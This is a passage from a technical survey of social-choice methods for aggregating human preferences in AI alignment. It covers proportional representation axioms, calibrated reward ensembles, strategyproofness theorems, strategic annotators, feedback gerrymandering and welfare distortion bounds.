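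The case for proportional representation is weakest on questions of fact. If 70% of annotators pick the correct dose of a medicine, a proportional model gives the wrong dose 30% of the time. The case is also weaker on contested topics. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a way to preserve disagreement in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, but concede that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on sensitive issues.

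Even on matters of taste, drawing answers at random in proportion to group size satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 80% of users want a and 20% want b, a model that always writes a satisfies 80% of them. A proportional model satisfies only 68% on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because it often gives people the other group's answer, but everyone sometimes gets the answer they want. Representing groups by size also doesn't account for how much people care. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) warns that drawing one person at random and adopting that person's ideal can serve a majority's weak preferences while disproportionately harming a minority.

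### Two axioms about group size

Kim and colleagues group annotators by their first choice. Let w_k be the share of annotators who rank response y_k first. Population-proportional alignment requires

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every response } y_k \text{ with } w_k > 0$$

where α is a positive number, at most 1, that may depend on the profile. At α = 1 the model writes each response exactly as often as annotators rank it first. At α = 0.5 every group gets at least half its share.

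The axiom alone is weak because α may depend on the profile. It only requires that every response somebody ranks first has a positive probability. A model that picks responses uniformly at random satisfies it, and so does KL-regularised training if the rewards are finite and the starting model gives every response a positive probability. The size of α therefore matters more than whether a rule satisfies the axiom.

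Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by misreporting. If the annotators who rank y_k first change their reported rankings in any way, the resulting policy π' must satisfy

$$\pi'(y_k) \le \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

At γ₁ = 1, no group can make the model write its favourite with a probability higher than the group's share of the population. So only a group that includes everyone can make the model write its favourite every time.

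Kim and colleagues show that Borda fails this test when 30% of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 45% rank b ≻ a ≻ c and 25% rank c ≻ a ≻ b. Response a wins with 1.3 points, against 1.2 for b and 0.5 for c. If the 45% group falsely reports b ≻ c ≻ a, then a drops to 0.85 points, c rises to 0.95 and b wins, so a minority has raised its favourite's probability of winning from 0 to 1. Maximal lotteries also fail, because in a nearly tied profile a third of the annotators can push their favourite's probability as close to 1 as they like.

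Kim and colleagues compare four rules, taking the first two without a KL penalty:

| Rule | Computable from pairwise shares | Monotonicity | Pareto optimality | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winner (reward learning) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
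| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one randomly drawn annotator, satisfies both new axioms perfectly. Its only "No" is in the first column.

### Why pairwise shares hide first choices

Two populations can split evenly on every pair and still have different first choices, as an earlier example showed. Any method that uses only pairwise shares must return the same policy for both, but exact proportionality requires a different policy for each. So no such method can implement random dictatorship.

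The problem doesn't depend on ties. Kim and colleagues' proof compares two populations. In one, two thirds of people rank a ≻ b ≻ c and one third rank c ≻ b ≻ a. The other is split equally between a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b. In both populations, two thirds prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, but nobody in the one and a third of people in the other rank b first.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example about public rankings of language models. It compares two populations of users and six models, a to f. For each pair of models, the share of users who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from a down to f in both. In one population, 40% of users like f best and a least. In the other, every user's favourite is a, b or c, so users who try only the top three models will find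 their favourite.

Asking each person more questions removes the obstacle. An annotator with a consistent ranking of m responses can identify a favourite in m − 1 comparisons. Haghtalab and colleagues ask each user for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k, and choose k models so that few users prefer any one excluded model to all k. They prove that the share of users who do is at most about 16/k. This bound is informative only when k exceeds 16, but their method did much better in experiments. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. The obstacle therefore comes from pooling isolated comparisons without recording who made them.

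### Bounding the size of each group

Kim and colleagues keep the pooled data and work out how large each group could be. Everyone who ranks y_i first also prefers it to each other response, so the group can be no larger than the smallest share that y_i wins in any pairwise vote:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y)$$

The policy then divides the probability in proportion to these upper bounds:

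$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the 30/45/25 profile, the calculation gives:

| Response | First choices | Upper bound u | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 30% | 0.55 | 44% |
| b | 45% | 0.45 | 36% |
| c | 25% | 0.25 | 20% |

Response a gets the highest probability although b has more first choices. The data can't rule out a population in which 55% rank a first, because a population where 55% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 20% rank b ≻ a ≻ c and 25% rank c ≻ b ≻ a has the same pairwise shares.

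Since each group's true share w_i is at most its upper bound u_i, every group gets at least 1/Σu of its share. Here the bounds add up to 1.25, so α is at least 0.8. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the data without knowing the true groups. With only two responses, the bounds equal the true shares and α = 1, so the population that splits 51/49 gets a model that gives the two responses 51% and 49% of the time.

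With m responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/m on every profile. If every pair splits evenly, some response gets a probability of at most 1/m, and half the annotators might rank it first. Kim and colleagues' rule always reaches this limit. For any two responses, u_i + u_j is at most P(y_i ≻ y_j) + P(y_j ≻ y_i) = 1, so the bounds sum to at most m/2. With 100 responses, the limit is only 2% of a group's share, although most profiles will allow more.

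The other guarantees follow from the same bounds. Moving a response up can't lower its own bound or raise anyone else's, so monotonicity holds. If everyone prefers y to y', the bound for y' is zero and the model never writes it. A group that misreports can't push the other responses' bounds below their true first-choice shares, which gives

$$\pi'(y_k) \le \frac{u_k}{u_k + 1 - w_k} \le \frac{1 + w_k}{2}$$

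The last expression is loose, since it would let a 20% group reach 60%. The middle expression can be exact. If the 45% group in the example buries a as before, the bound for a falls to 0.30 and the probability of b rises from 36% to 45%.

Near-duplicates are a serious weakness of the rule. If the 51/49 population is also offered a paraphrase b' that annotators like exactly as much as b, they choose between b and b' at random. The bounds are then 0.51 for a and 0.49 each for b and b', so the model writes a only 34% of the time and the 49% group gets the other 66%. With ten versions of b, a would appear 9% of the time. Random dictatorship doesn't have this problem, because the copies would share the 49%. Developers would therefore have to group equivalent responses before applying the rule.

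### Trading proportionality for majority support

Proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency can't hold together. In the 51/49 population, Condorcet consistency requires the model never to write b, but proportional alignment requires b to have some chance. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that lets developers choose a compromise. They call it β, but it is separate from the β of the KL penalty, so κ is clearer:

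$$\pi(y_i) \propto u_i \, e^{\kappa u_i}$$

At κ = 0 this is the original rule. As κ grows, probability moves to the response with the highest bound. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because only a Condorcet winner can have a bound above one half. In the 30/45/25 profile, κ = 10 gives 76% to a, 23% to b and 2% to c.

The order of the other responses can still contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 30% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 10% rank b ≻ c ≻ a, 30% rank c ≻ a ≻ b and 30% rank c ≻ b ≻ a. Then 60% prefer a to b, but a's bound is 0.3, because only 30% prefer a to c, while b's bound is 0.4. The model therefore outputs b more often than a at every finite κ.

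### Tests on films and language models

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 comparisons and measured how often each method's recommendation beat a random film. The win rate was 77.8% for reward learning and 77.1% for Nash learning, both with α = 0. The proportional rule had a win rate of 59.9% with α = 0.49. As κ increased, its win rate gradually rose to 77.8% and its α fell to 0. A group that misreported gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward learning, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proportional rule at κ = 1.

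In this case, proportionality eliminated about two thirds of reward learning's advantage over picking films at random.

The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to name a favourite colour out of ten. The comparisons came from 1,000 simulated annotators. The win rate is measured against the model before fine-tuning.

| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 61.6% | 0.088 |
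| κ = 0.0001 | 68.8% | 0.024 |
| κ = 0.01 | 69.6% | 0.018 |
| κ = 1 | 84.3% | 0.0003 |
| DPO | 85.7% | 0.0000 |

Kim and colleagues' formula can't produce these numbers, which they read as a clear trade-off controlled by κ. With ten responses, the exact rule guarantees an α of at least 0.2 and naming colours uniformly at random guarantees 0.1, but the trained model reached only 0.088. Raising κ from 0 to 0.0001 should change each probability by about a hundredth of a percent at most, yet α fell by almost three quarters. Even at κ = 1, the exact rule would keep α above 0.07. Most of the decline must come from the training procedure, which estimates the bounds with a neural network and then fits the policy to them.

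The last test used 52,000 ordinary instructions and two simulated groups, with 80% and 20% of the annotators. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for each group and classified the trained model's answers. With two groups, an exact rule would reach α = 1. When one group wanted answers for a schoolchild and the other wanted answers for a PhD student, α was 0.13 under DPO and 0.14 at κ = 0, which means that one group got only about a seventh of its share. When one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones, α was 0.38 under DPO and 0.50 at κ = 0. These results show that the method can run on a language model, but they do not yet show that it makes the model represent groups in proportion to their size.

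### Looking beyond first choices

Both axioms depend only on annotators' first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 51% rank a ≻ c ≻ b and 49% rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and everyone likes c almost as much as their favourite. A perfectly proportional model never writes c and gives each person their least favourite answer about half the time. Kim and colleagues' rule would write c a third of the time, but only because the pairwise shares are consistent with 49% ranking c first.

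Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, look further down the rankings. They replace n annotators' rankings with a smaller number k, each of which could guide its own model. Their three axioms have the same form. If at least t·n/k annotators do one of the following, at least t of the k new rankings must do it too:

- Positional proportionality: place a particular response in the top ℓ positions.
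- Pairwise proportionality: rank one particular response above another.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: rank a particular set of responses above all others.

Suppose two annotators rank a ≻ c ≻ b, two rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and k = 2. The new rankings a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c match the first choices exactly but fail positional proportionality, because all four annotators put c in their top two and neither new ranking has c there.

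The first and third axioms can each be satisfied for every set of rankings, and fast algorithms exist for both. Pairwise proportionality cannot always be satisfied when compressing n rankings into k, where k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2. The proof's smallest counterexample compresses four rankings of 24 responses into two. An exhaustive search found no such failure with seven or fewer responses, so the problem may be rare for short lists. Pairwise proportionality can always be satisfied when preferences are single-peaked.

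### Ensembles that reproduce the pairwise split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* asks for a similar match between a small collection and the population, but only on average. The collection is an ensemble of k reward functions with weights v₁ to v_k that add up to 1. The share of the ensemble that prefers y to y' is

$$\hat{p}(y \succ y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(y')\big]$$

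where the indicator **1** is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat{p}(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. Developers would then train a separate policy on each reward function.

Halpern and colleagues' main theorem is that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough, however many annotators or responses there are. To prove it, they imagine drawing k annotators at random and giving their true reward functions equal weight. On any pair, the share of the sample that prefers y has variance P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all samples is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample has an error no larger than that. Eight reward functions guarantee a typical error of at most 18 percentage points,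 and 25 guarantee at most 10 points.

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, since nobody observes annotators' true rewards. Finding a perfect one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known shares. A further theorem shows that developers can remove outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with the population far more than the best single reward does, with a limited loss of calibration. This helps little where annotators are divided. In MultiPref, even a reward that always matches the majority disagrees with 37% of choices, so no reward could disagree three times as often, because that would exceed 100%.

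In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train each new model to predict the error left by the previous ones, then readjust all the weights. They trained eight models this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On prompts outside the training data, ensembles of two to four models were already better calibrated than any single reward could be, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

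An ensemble can win that comparison without learning anything, because the comparison treats a single reward as predicting 0% or 100% on every pair. For example, an arbitrary reward function combined with its exact opposite, at equal weights, predicts 50% every time. If a share p of annotators is in the majority on a pair, this ensemble has a squared error of (p − 1/2)², and the best single reward has (1 − p)². The single reward's error is larger by 3/4 − p, so the ensemble does better overall when the average majority share is below 3/4.

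| Dataset | Pairs | Average majority share | Lead of the empty ensemble over the best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM (scores from models) | 263,256 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the single reward is therefore weak evidence on MultiPref and much better evidence on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. A stronger baseline would be one Bradley–Terry reward model, whose differences in reward already translate into percentages. Halpern and colleagues also found that the models in each ensemble ranked new responses differently. This variety alone doesn't show that each model represents a view that people hold, because a reward and its opposite differ as much as possible even if nobody holds the opposite view.

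Pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee that groups get their favourites either. Suppose half the annotators rank b ≻ a ≻ c and half rank c ≻ a ≻ b. An ensemble of two equally weighted policies, one ranking a ≻ b ≻ c and the other c ≻ b ≻ a, is perfectly calibrated because the annotators and the policies both split evenly on every pair. If developers draw one policy at random and use its top response, response a appears half the time although no annotator ranks it first, and response b never appears although half the annotators rank it first. Kim and colleagues' rule would give each response a probability of one third. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that first choices can't be inferred from pairwise data, and suggest asking annotators to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

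The practical advantage of an ensemble over a single randomised policy is that developers don't have to draw from it at random. They can show a user several answers side by side, merge them into one, or choose the policy that fits the user's stated preference. With the last option, a user who asks for a religious reply could get one every time, whether 49% or 5% of annotators share that preference, provided the ensemble contains a policy that writes such replies.

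## Annotators who misreport their preferences

Every rule so far treats annotators' reports as their true preferences. But an annotator who knows how the developers will combine the comparisons may get a model they like better by lying. In the 60/40 profile, for instance, the 60% group can make its favourite win the Borda count by falsely ranking c above b. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever that annotator truly prefers and whatever the others report. This is stricter than bounded manipulability, which only limits how much a group can gain.

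An and Du expect annotators to have an incentive to misreport their preferences once they understand the aggregation rule. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators who systematically mislabel so that a model will favour their own narratives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists ideological motives, alongside inattention. Chatbot users who rate answers have a more personal stake, since they will use the resulting model. They are also harder to check, because developers can hold paid professionals to contracts and test them on questions with known answers, but can't do this with anonymous users, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out.

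### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof rule must have a dictator if it accepts every profile of rankings, picks one response without using chance, and allows at least three different responses to win. A dictator is an annotator whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. With only two possible winners, majority vote is strategyproof without a dictator, because voting for the response you like less can never help you.

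Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg found a proof that uses menus. With two annotators and a strategyproof rule, the second annotator's menu is the set of responses they can still make win after the first annotator reports a ranking. The second always gets their favourite from this menu, since otherwise they would gain by lying. Let x be the first annotator's favourite among the possible winners.

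1. The menu contains x. Some pair of reports makes x win. If the second annotator submits their half of that pair, the first can obtain x, so an honest report must obtain it too.
2. The menu depends only on x. Suppose two rankings with x on top led to different menus, and only the first menu included z. If the second annotator ranks z first and x second, z wins under the first ranking and x under the second. Someone who truly held the first ranking would then report the second.
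3. The menu contains either x alone or every possible winner. Suppose it contained x and y but not z. If the second annotator ranks z first and y second, y wins. A first annotator who truly ranks x ≻ z ≻ y would then do better to name z as their favourite, because that puts z on the menu and makes it win.
4. The same case applies for every favourite. Suppose naming x left only x on the menu, but naming y left everything on it. A first annotator who ranks y ≻ x ≻ z, facing someone who ranks z first, would get z by being honest and x by naming x.

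So either the menu always contains only the first annotator's favourite, which makes the first annotator the dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes the second annotator the dictator. The result extends to any finite number of annotators.

An and Du suggest Condorcet-consistent rules as less manipulable than Borda. Those rules may reward misreporting less often, but the theorem applies to them too.

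### What randomising allows

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into probabilities. Such a rule is strategyproof if no lie raises an annotator's expected utility, for any utilities that fit the annotator's ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules, each of which either gives only one annotator any influence or allows only two fixed responses to win.

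One rule of the second kind draws two responses at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is strategyproof but can choose a response that everyone ranks near the bottom. If there are at least three responses and the rule must respect unanimity, the only strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, with each annotator's chance of being drawn fixed in advance. Gibbard introduced this rule as one of several "unattractive" examples.

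The theorem assumes rankings without ties, but annotators may like two paraphrases equally. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker form of strategyproofness. Efficiency here compares whole lotteries.

Restricting the utilities that annotators can have doesn't necessarily help either. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers annotators who like their second choice almost as much as their first. As that gap shrinks, no strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can guarantee a response a probability of being chosen noticeably higher than its share of first places. If 90 of 100 annotators rank a response first, the guaranteed probability can't be much more than 90%.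 Near-duplicate responses would create such small gaps.

### One strategic annotator in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these ideas to reward learning. Each of k annotators has a linear reward with private weights and judges n comparisons. An honest annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with those weights when choosing, while a strategic annotator chooses as if the weights were different. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward.

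They show that two existing methods can be manipulated. One, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's reward cautiously and maximises the average. Suppose annotator 1 has weights (1, 0), annotator 2 has weights (0, 1), and there is enough data to estimate both exactly.

| Response | Features | Annotator 1's true reward | Annotator 2's true reward | Annotator 1's reward if reporting (1, −1) |
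|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, a wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins, which raises annotator 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. If annotator 2 has weights (0.5, 0.5), the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

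A single annotator who lies can also destroy nearly all the benefit to everyone else. In their construction with eleven annotators, response a gives ten of them a reward of about 0.1 each. Response b gives the eleventh a reward of 0.01 and scores almost 1 on a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator labels as though that feature had a weight of 1, b's reported total narrowly exceeds a's, so b is chosen and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01.

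Their main theorem applies to every strategyproof method, however much data it uses. If there are k annotators and each one's favourite response has a reward of 1, then in the worst case the average reward is at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible, and at most 1/k of it. With ten annotators, the average can be as low as 0.1 when 1 was possible.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each response has its own feature, so every ranking is possible. Each annotator gives a reward of 1 to their first choice, just under 1 to their second and almost nothing to the rest. With unlimited data, a deterministic strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must have a dictator or at most two possible winners. Suppose the dictator ranks *a* first and *b* second, while everyone else ranks *b* first and *a* last. The method chooses *a*, whose average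 reward across k annotators is about 1/k, although the average for *b* is almost 1. If only two responses can win, every annotator may rank two others above them, and the winner's average reward is then close to zero.

For randomised methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a profile in which every annotator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks the shared second choice, so its average is again about 1/k. This part of the proof has a gap. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be the best strategy for all utilities that fit a ranking, but the voting rule in the proof is only guaranteed to meet this condition for the one set of rewards used to build it. The argument is sound for randomised methods that use only rankings, but it doesn't cover methods that also use how strongly annotators prefer one response to another.

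### Taking the median annotator

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by assuming that the average feature values policies can achieve fill a box, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose collective weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose weight is negative, which makes every feature a separate choice between two options.

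Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), fits each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. If the developers knew the reported weights exactly, annotators would do best to report honestly. An annotator who likes a feature can't gain by reporting a negative weight, because that can only pull the median down. Exaggerating a positive weight doesn't change whether the median is positive.

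With limited data, estimation errors can change a sign by accident, so the guarantee is approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator's gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of features, C is a constant, and κ_i is larger when the annotator's comparisons give little information about some of the policies that training could choose. Annotators can't influence κ_i, since it depends on which pairs they see and not on their answers.

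The bound on the method's loss of average reward has two parts. One grows with k√(d/n), so with 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would need far more than 100,000 comparisons to make it small, unless the constants are favourable. The other comes from using the median instead of the mean, and shrinks as annotators are added only if the median and mean lead to the same decision. If 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and 30% give it −4, the median is 1 but the mean is −0.5, so the method maximises a feature that it should minimise, however many annotators there are. The lemma behind this part of the bound omits the condition that the two decisions match, which a symmetrical distribution of weights would meet.

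The box assumption is also demanding. For a single prompt with ten features, it requires a response at each of the box's 1,024 corners, including, for example, one that is both very short and very detailed. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

### Strategyproof rules when rewards are linear

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* finds a wider class of strategyproof rules without the box. In its setting, the trained model faces questions z that each offer two responses. Let α_z be the difference between their feature vectors and p_z the probability that the model chooses the first. The model's impact, and the welfare of annotator i compared with a model that flips a coin, are

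$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big], \qquad U_i = \langle \theta_i, \psi \rangle$$

Welfare depends on the model only through ψ, so a rule for combining preferences amounts to a rule for choosing ψ. The paper proves that such a rule is strategyproof exactly when each annotator has a menu of impacts that depends only on the others' reports, and the rule always gives every annotator their favourite from their menu. This result, which again uses Barberà and Peleg's idea, describes all strategyproof rules but doesn't show how to construct them. The paper notes that finding an explicit description is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a finite set of alternatives.

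The paper constructs one large family of aggregation procedures, called voting by issues. Annotators vote on each question separately, and extra votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it. The family includes majority voting on every question and random dictatorship, in which the model chooses each response with a probability equal to its (weighted) share of the votes. A single model can reproduce random dictatorship's average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as developers like, so they don't need a separate model for each annotator.

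Majority voting succeeds here because every question has only two answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues' impossibility proof assumes a prompt with several possible responses, as is normal for a chatbot that writes its own text.

Under the same conditions, standard RLHF is itself strategyproof if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. The 60/40 example is consistent with this because the model there writes only the top response, so a false report about b and c has no downside for the liar. If the model also had to choose between b and c, the lie would make it pick c more often, which the liar doesn't want.

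The result fails when choices have Bradley–Terry noise. Under RLHF, more consistent choices then count as stronger preferences, so annotators always benefit from exaggerating. An annotator who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time does better by picking it 95% of the time, and better still by picking it every time.

However, ignoring strength of preference can reduce total welfare. Suppose that, compared with a coin flip between two responses, the first is worth 10 to one annotator and −1 to each of nine others, while the second is worth −10 to that annotator and 1 to each of the others. The first response has a total of 1, but random dictatorship chooses the second 90% of the time, for an expected total of −0.8. The paper proves that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable welfare. On four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations,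 trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because such lopsided preferences did not arise.

### Many annotators who can't see each other's labels

The 1/k bound gets worse as annotators are added, but each annotator's influence usually shrinks. With 1,000 annotators in the 60/40 profile, b leads a by 200 Borda points and each lie takes one point from b, so more than 200 people would have to lie to change the winner. A KL penalty makes the policy respond gradually, so even one lie would have a small effect. Under the theorem, even a tiny gain from lying counts as a failure, but a developer could reasonably tolerate it. In practice, the important factor is each person's share of the labels, which can be large on specialised prompts that few annotators are qualified to judge.

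Annotators have less reason to tell some lies when they don't know other people's labels. Burying b below c helps only if b is the main rival to the annotator's favorite, and it can backfire if c is. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) shows that impossibility results hold even when voters know only the distribution from which the other votes come, so ignorance doesn't always make honesty optimal. It also doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, which benefits an annotator under noisy RLHF whatever the others do.

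Paid annotators have a reason to satisfy whoever checks their work, and they may care more about that than about the model's eventual behaviour. The economics survey describes payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can reward honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check against. Simpler schemes that pay annotators for agreeing with each other work better for questions of fact than for questions of taste, because they give annotators with unusual preferences a reason to hide them.

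The closest evidence of strategic feedback comes from recommender systems. In an online experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants, even older ones, changed their behaviour when they believed this would improve their recommendations. In a follow-up survey, people reported doing the same on the platforms they use, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it. But these users received the whole benefit of shaping their own recommendations, whereas a paid annotator shares the benefit with everyone who uses the model. The result therefore applies better to chatbots that learn from each user's ratings than to paid annotation.

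Careless or unsettled answers are much better documented in RLHF data than strategic ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent annotators, many verdicts about harm flipped and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But this filter would not catch strategic annotators. Someone who exaggerates gives unusually consistent answers, so removing inconsistent annotators would increase that person's influence.

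### Honest annotators and a strategic developer

Strategyproofness limits what annotators can gain by misreporting, but the people who assign the work can also steer the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with existing judgments of chatbot safety. In their simulation, each of 104 people judged three of 104 responses. An algorithm used people's past judgments to predict who would call which response unsafe, then assigned the work to collect as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Everyone's workload, the number of judges per response and the gender balance of each panel stayed the same, and all the judgments were genuine.

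A model trained on these judgments flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past judgments. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%. In a second dataset, where 48 people rated hazards in road videos, the researchers could raise the share of videos the model flagged as highly hazardous by 12 percentage points or lower it by 9.

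For the videos, the gap between the two directions narrowed when a fixed rule that did not depend on judgments made some of the assignments. An auditor could not have detected the manipulation just by checking how many people took part and from which groups, and would also need to know who judged which items.

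## Average welfare as the standard

Most of the axioms so far concern how a rule responds to rankings. Another way to judge a rule is by the average welfare it produces, meaning how much people value the responses they get, on average. On this view, an axiom matters only if rules that satisfy it tend to leave people better off.

Unanimity is consistent with the average welfare standard, because a response that everyone prefers also has the higher average value. The majority axioms can conflict with this standard. Suppose 60% of annotators value response y 0.1 more than y', while 40% value y' 1.0 more than y. Under the majority axioms, y must win, but y' is better on average by 0.34 (0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1).

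The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses to justify its welfare measure. If society's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so counting everyone equally is a further assumption.

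### Why comparisons don't reveal welfare

If annotators always choose the response they value more, 60% choose y in the example above. The same share would choose y if both groups preferred their choice by an equal margin, say 0.5, but then y would be better on average by 0.1. The developers see the same data in both cases.

Noisy choices make it a little easier to learn average rewards, because people who barely care choose almost at random. But Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn average rewards from anonymous comparisons, even noisy ones. This holds even with unlimited data, only two responses and only two types of annotator, as long as choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap.

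One of the proofs uses a robust version of Arrow's theorem. The connection is easiest to see when annotators report exact rankings of three or more responses. Suppose a rule could always turn those rankings into the ranking by average reward.

- It would satisfy unanimity.
- It would have no dictator, because the other annotators might care enough to outweigh any one person.
- It would satisfy independence, because the average rewards of a and b don't depend on c.

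Arrow proved that no such rule exists.

Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that, when choices are noisy, comparisons would identify average welfare if the chance of choosing y rose linearly with the reward gap. The logistic curve instead flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader:

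| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. Standard reward learning therefore ranks it first.

### Distortion and comparison noise

Developers who can't find the best response may still be able to guarantee a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how good. They give every annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and write W(π) for the average utility of a policy π. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

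$$\frac{\max_{\pi^*} W(\pi^*)}{W(\pi)}$$

where π is the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half the best possible average.

Each annotator chooses with Bradley–Terry noise based on their own utilities:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u(y)-u(y')]\big)$$

The number η describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At η = 0 they toss a coin, and as η grows they make fewer mistakes. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is separate from the β of the KL penalty.)

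When each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

once the number of responses is large.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.1 more | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 more | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 |
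| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse, because annotators' mistakes are the only sign of how much they care. But with very noisy annotators, developers need far more comparisons to detect any preference at all.

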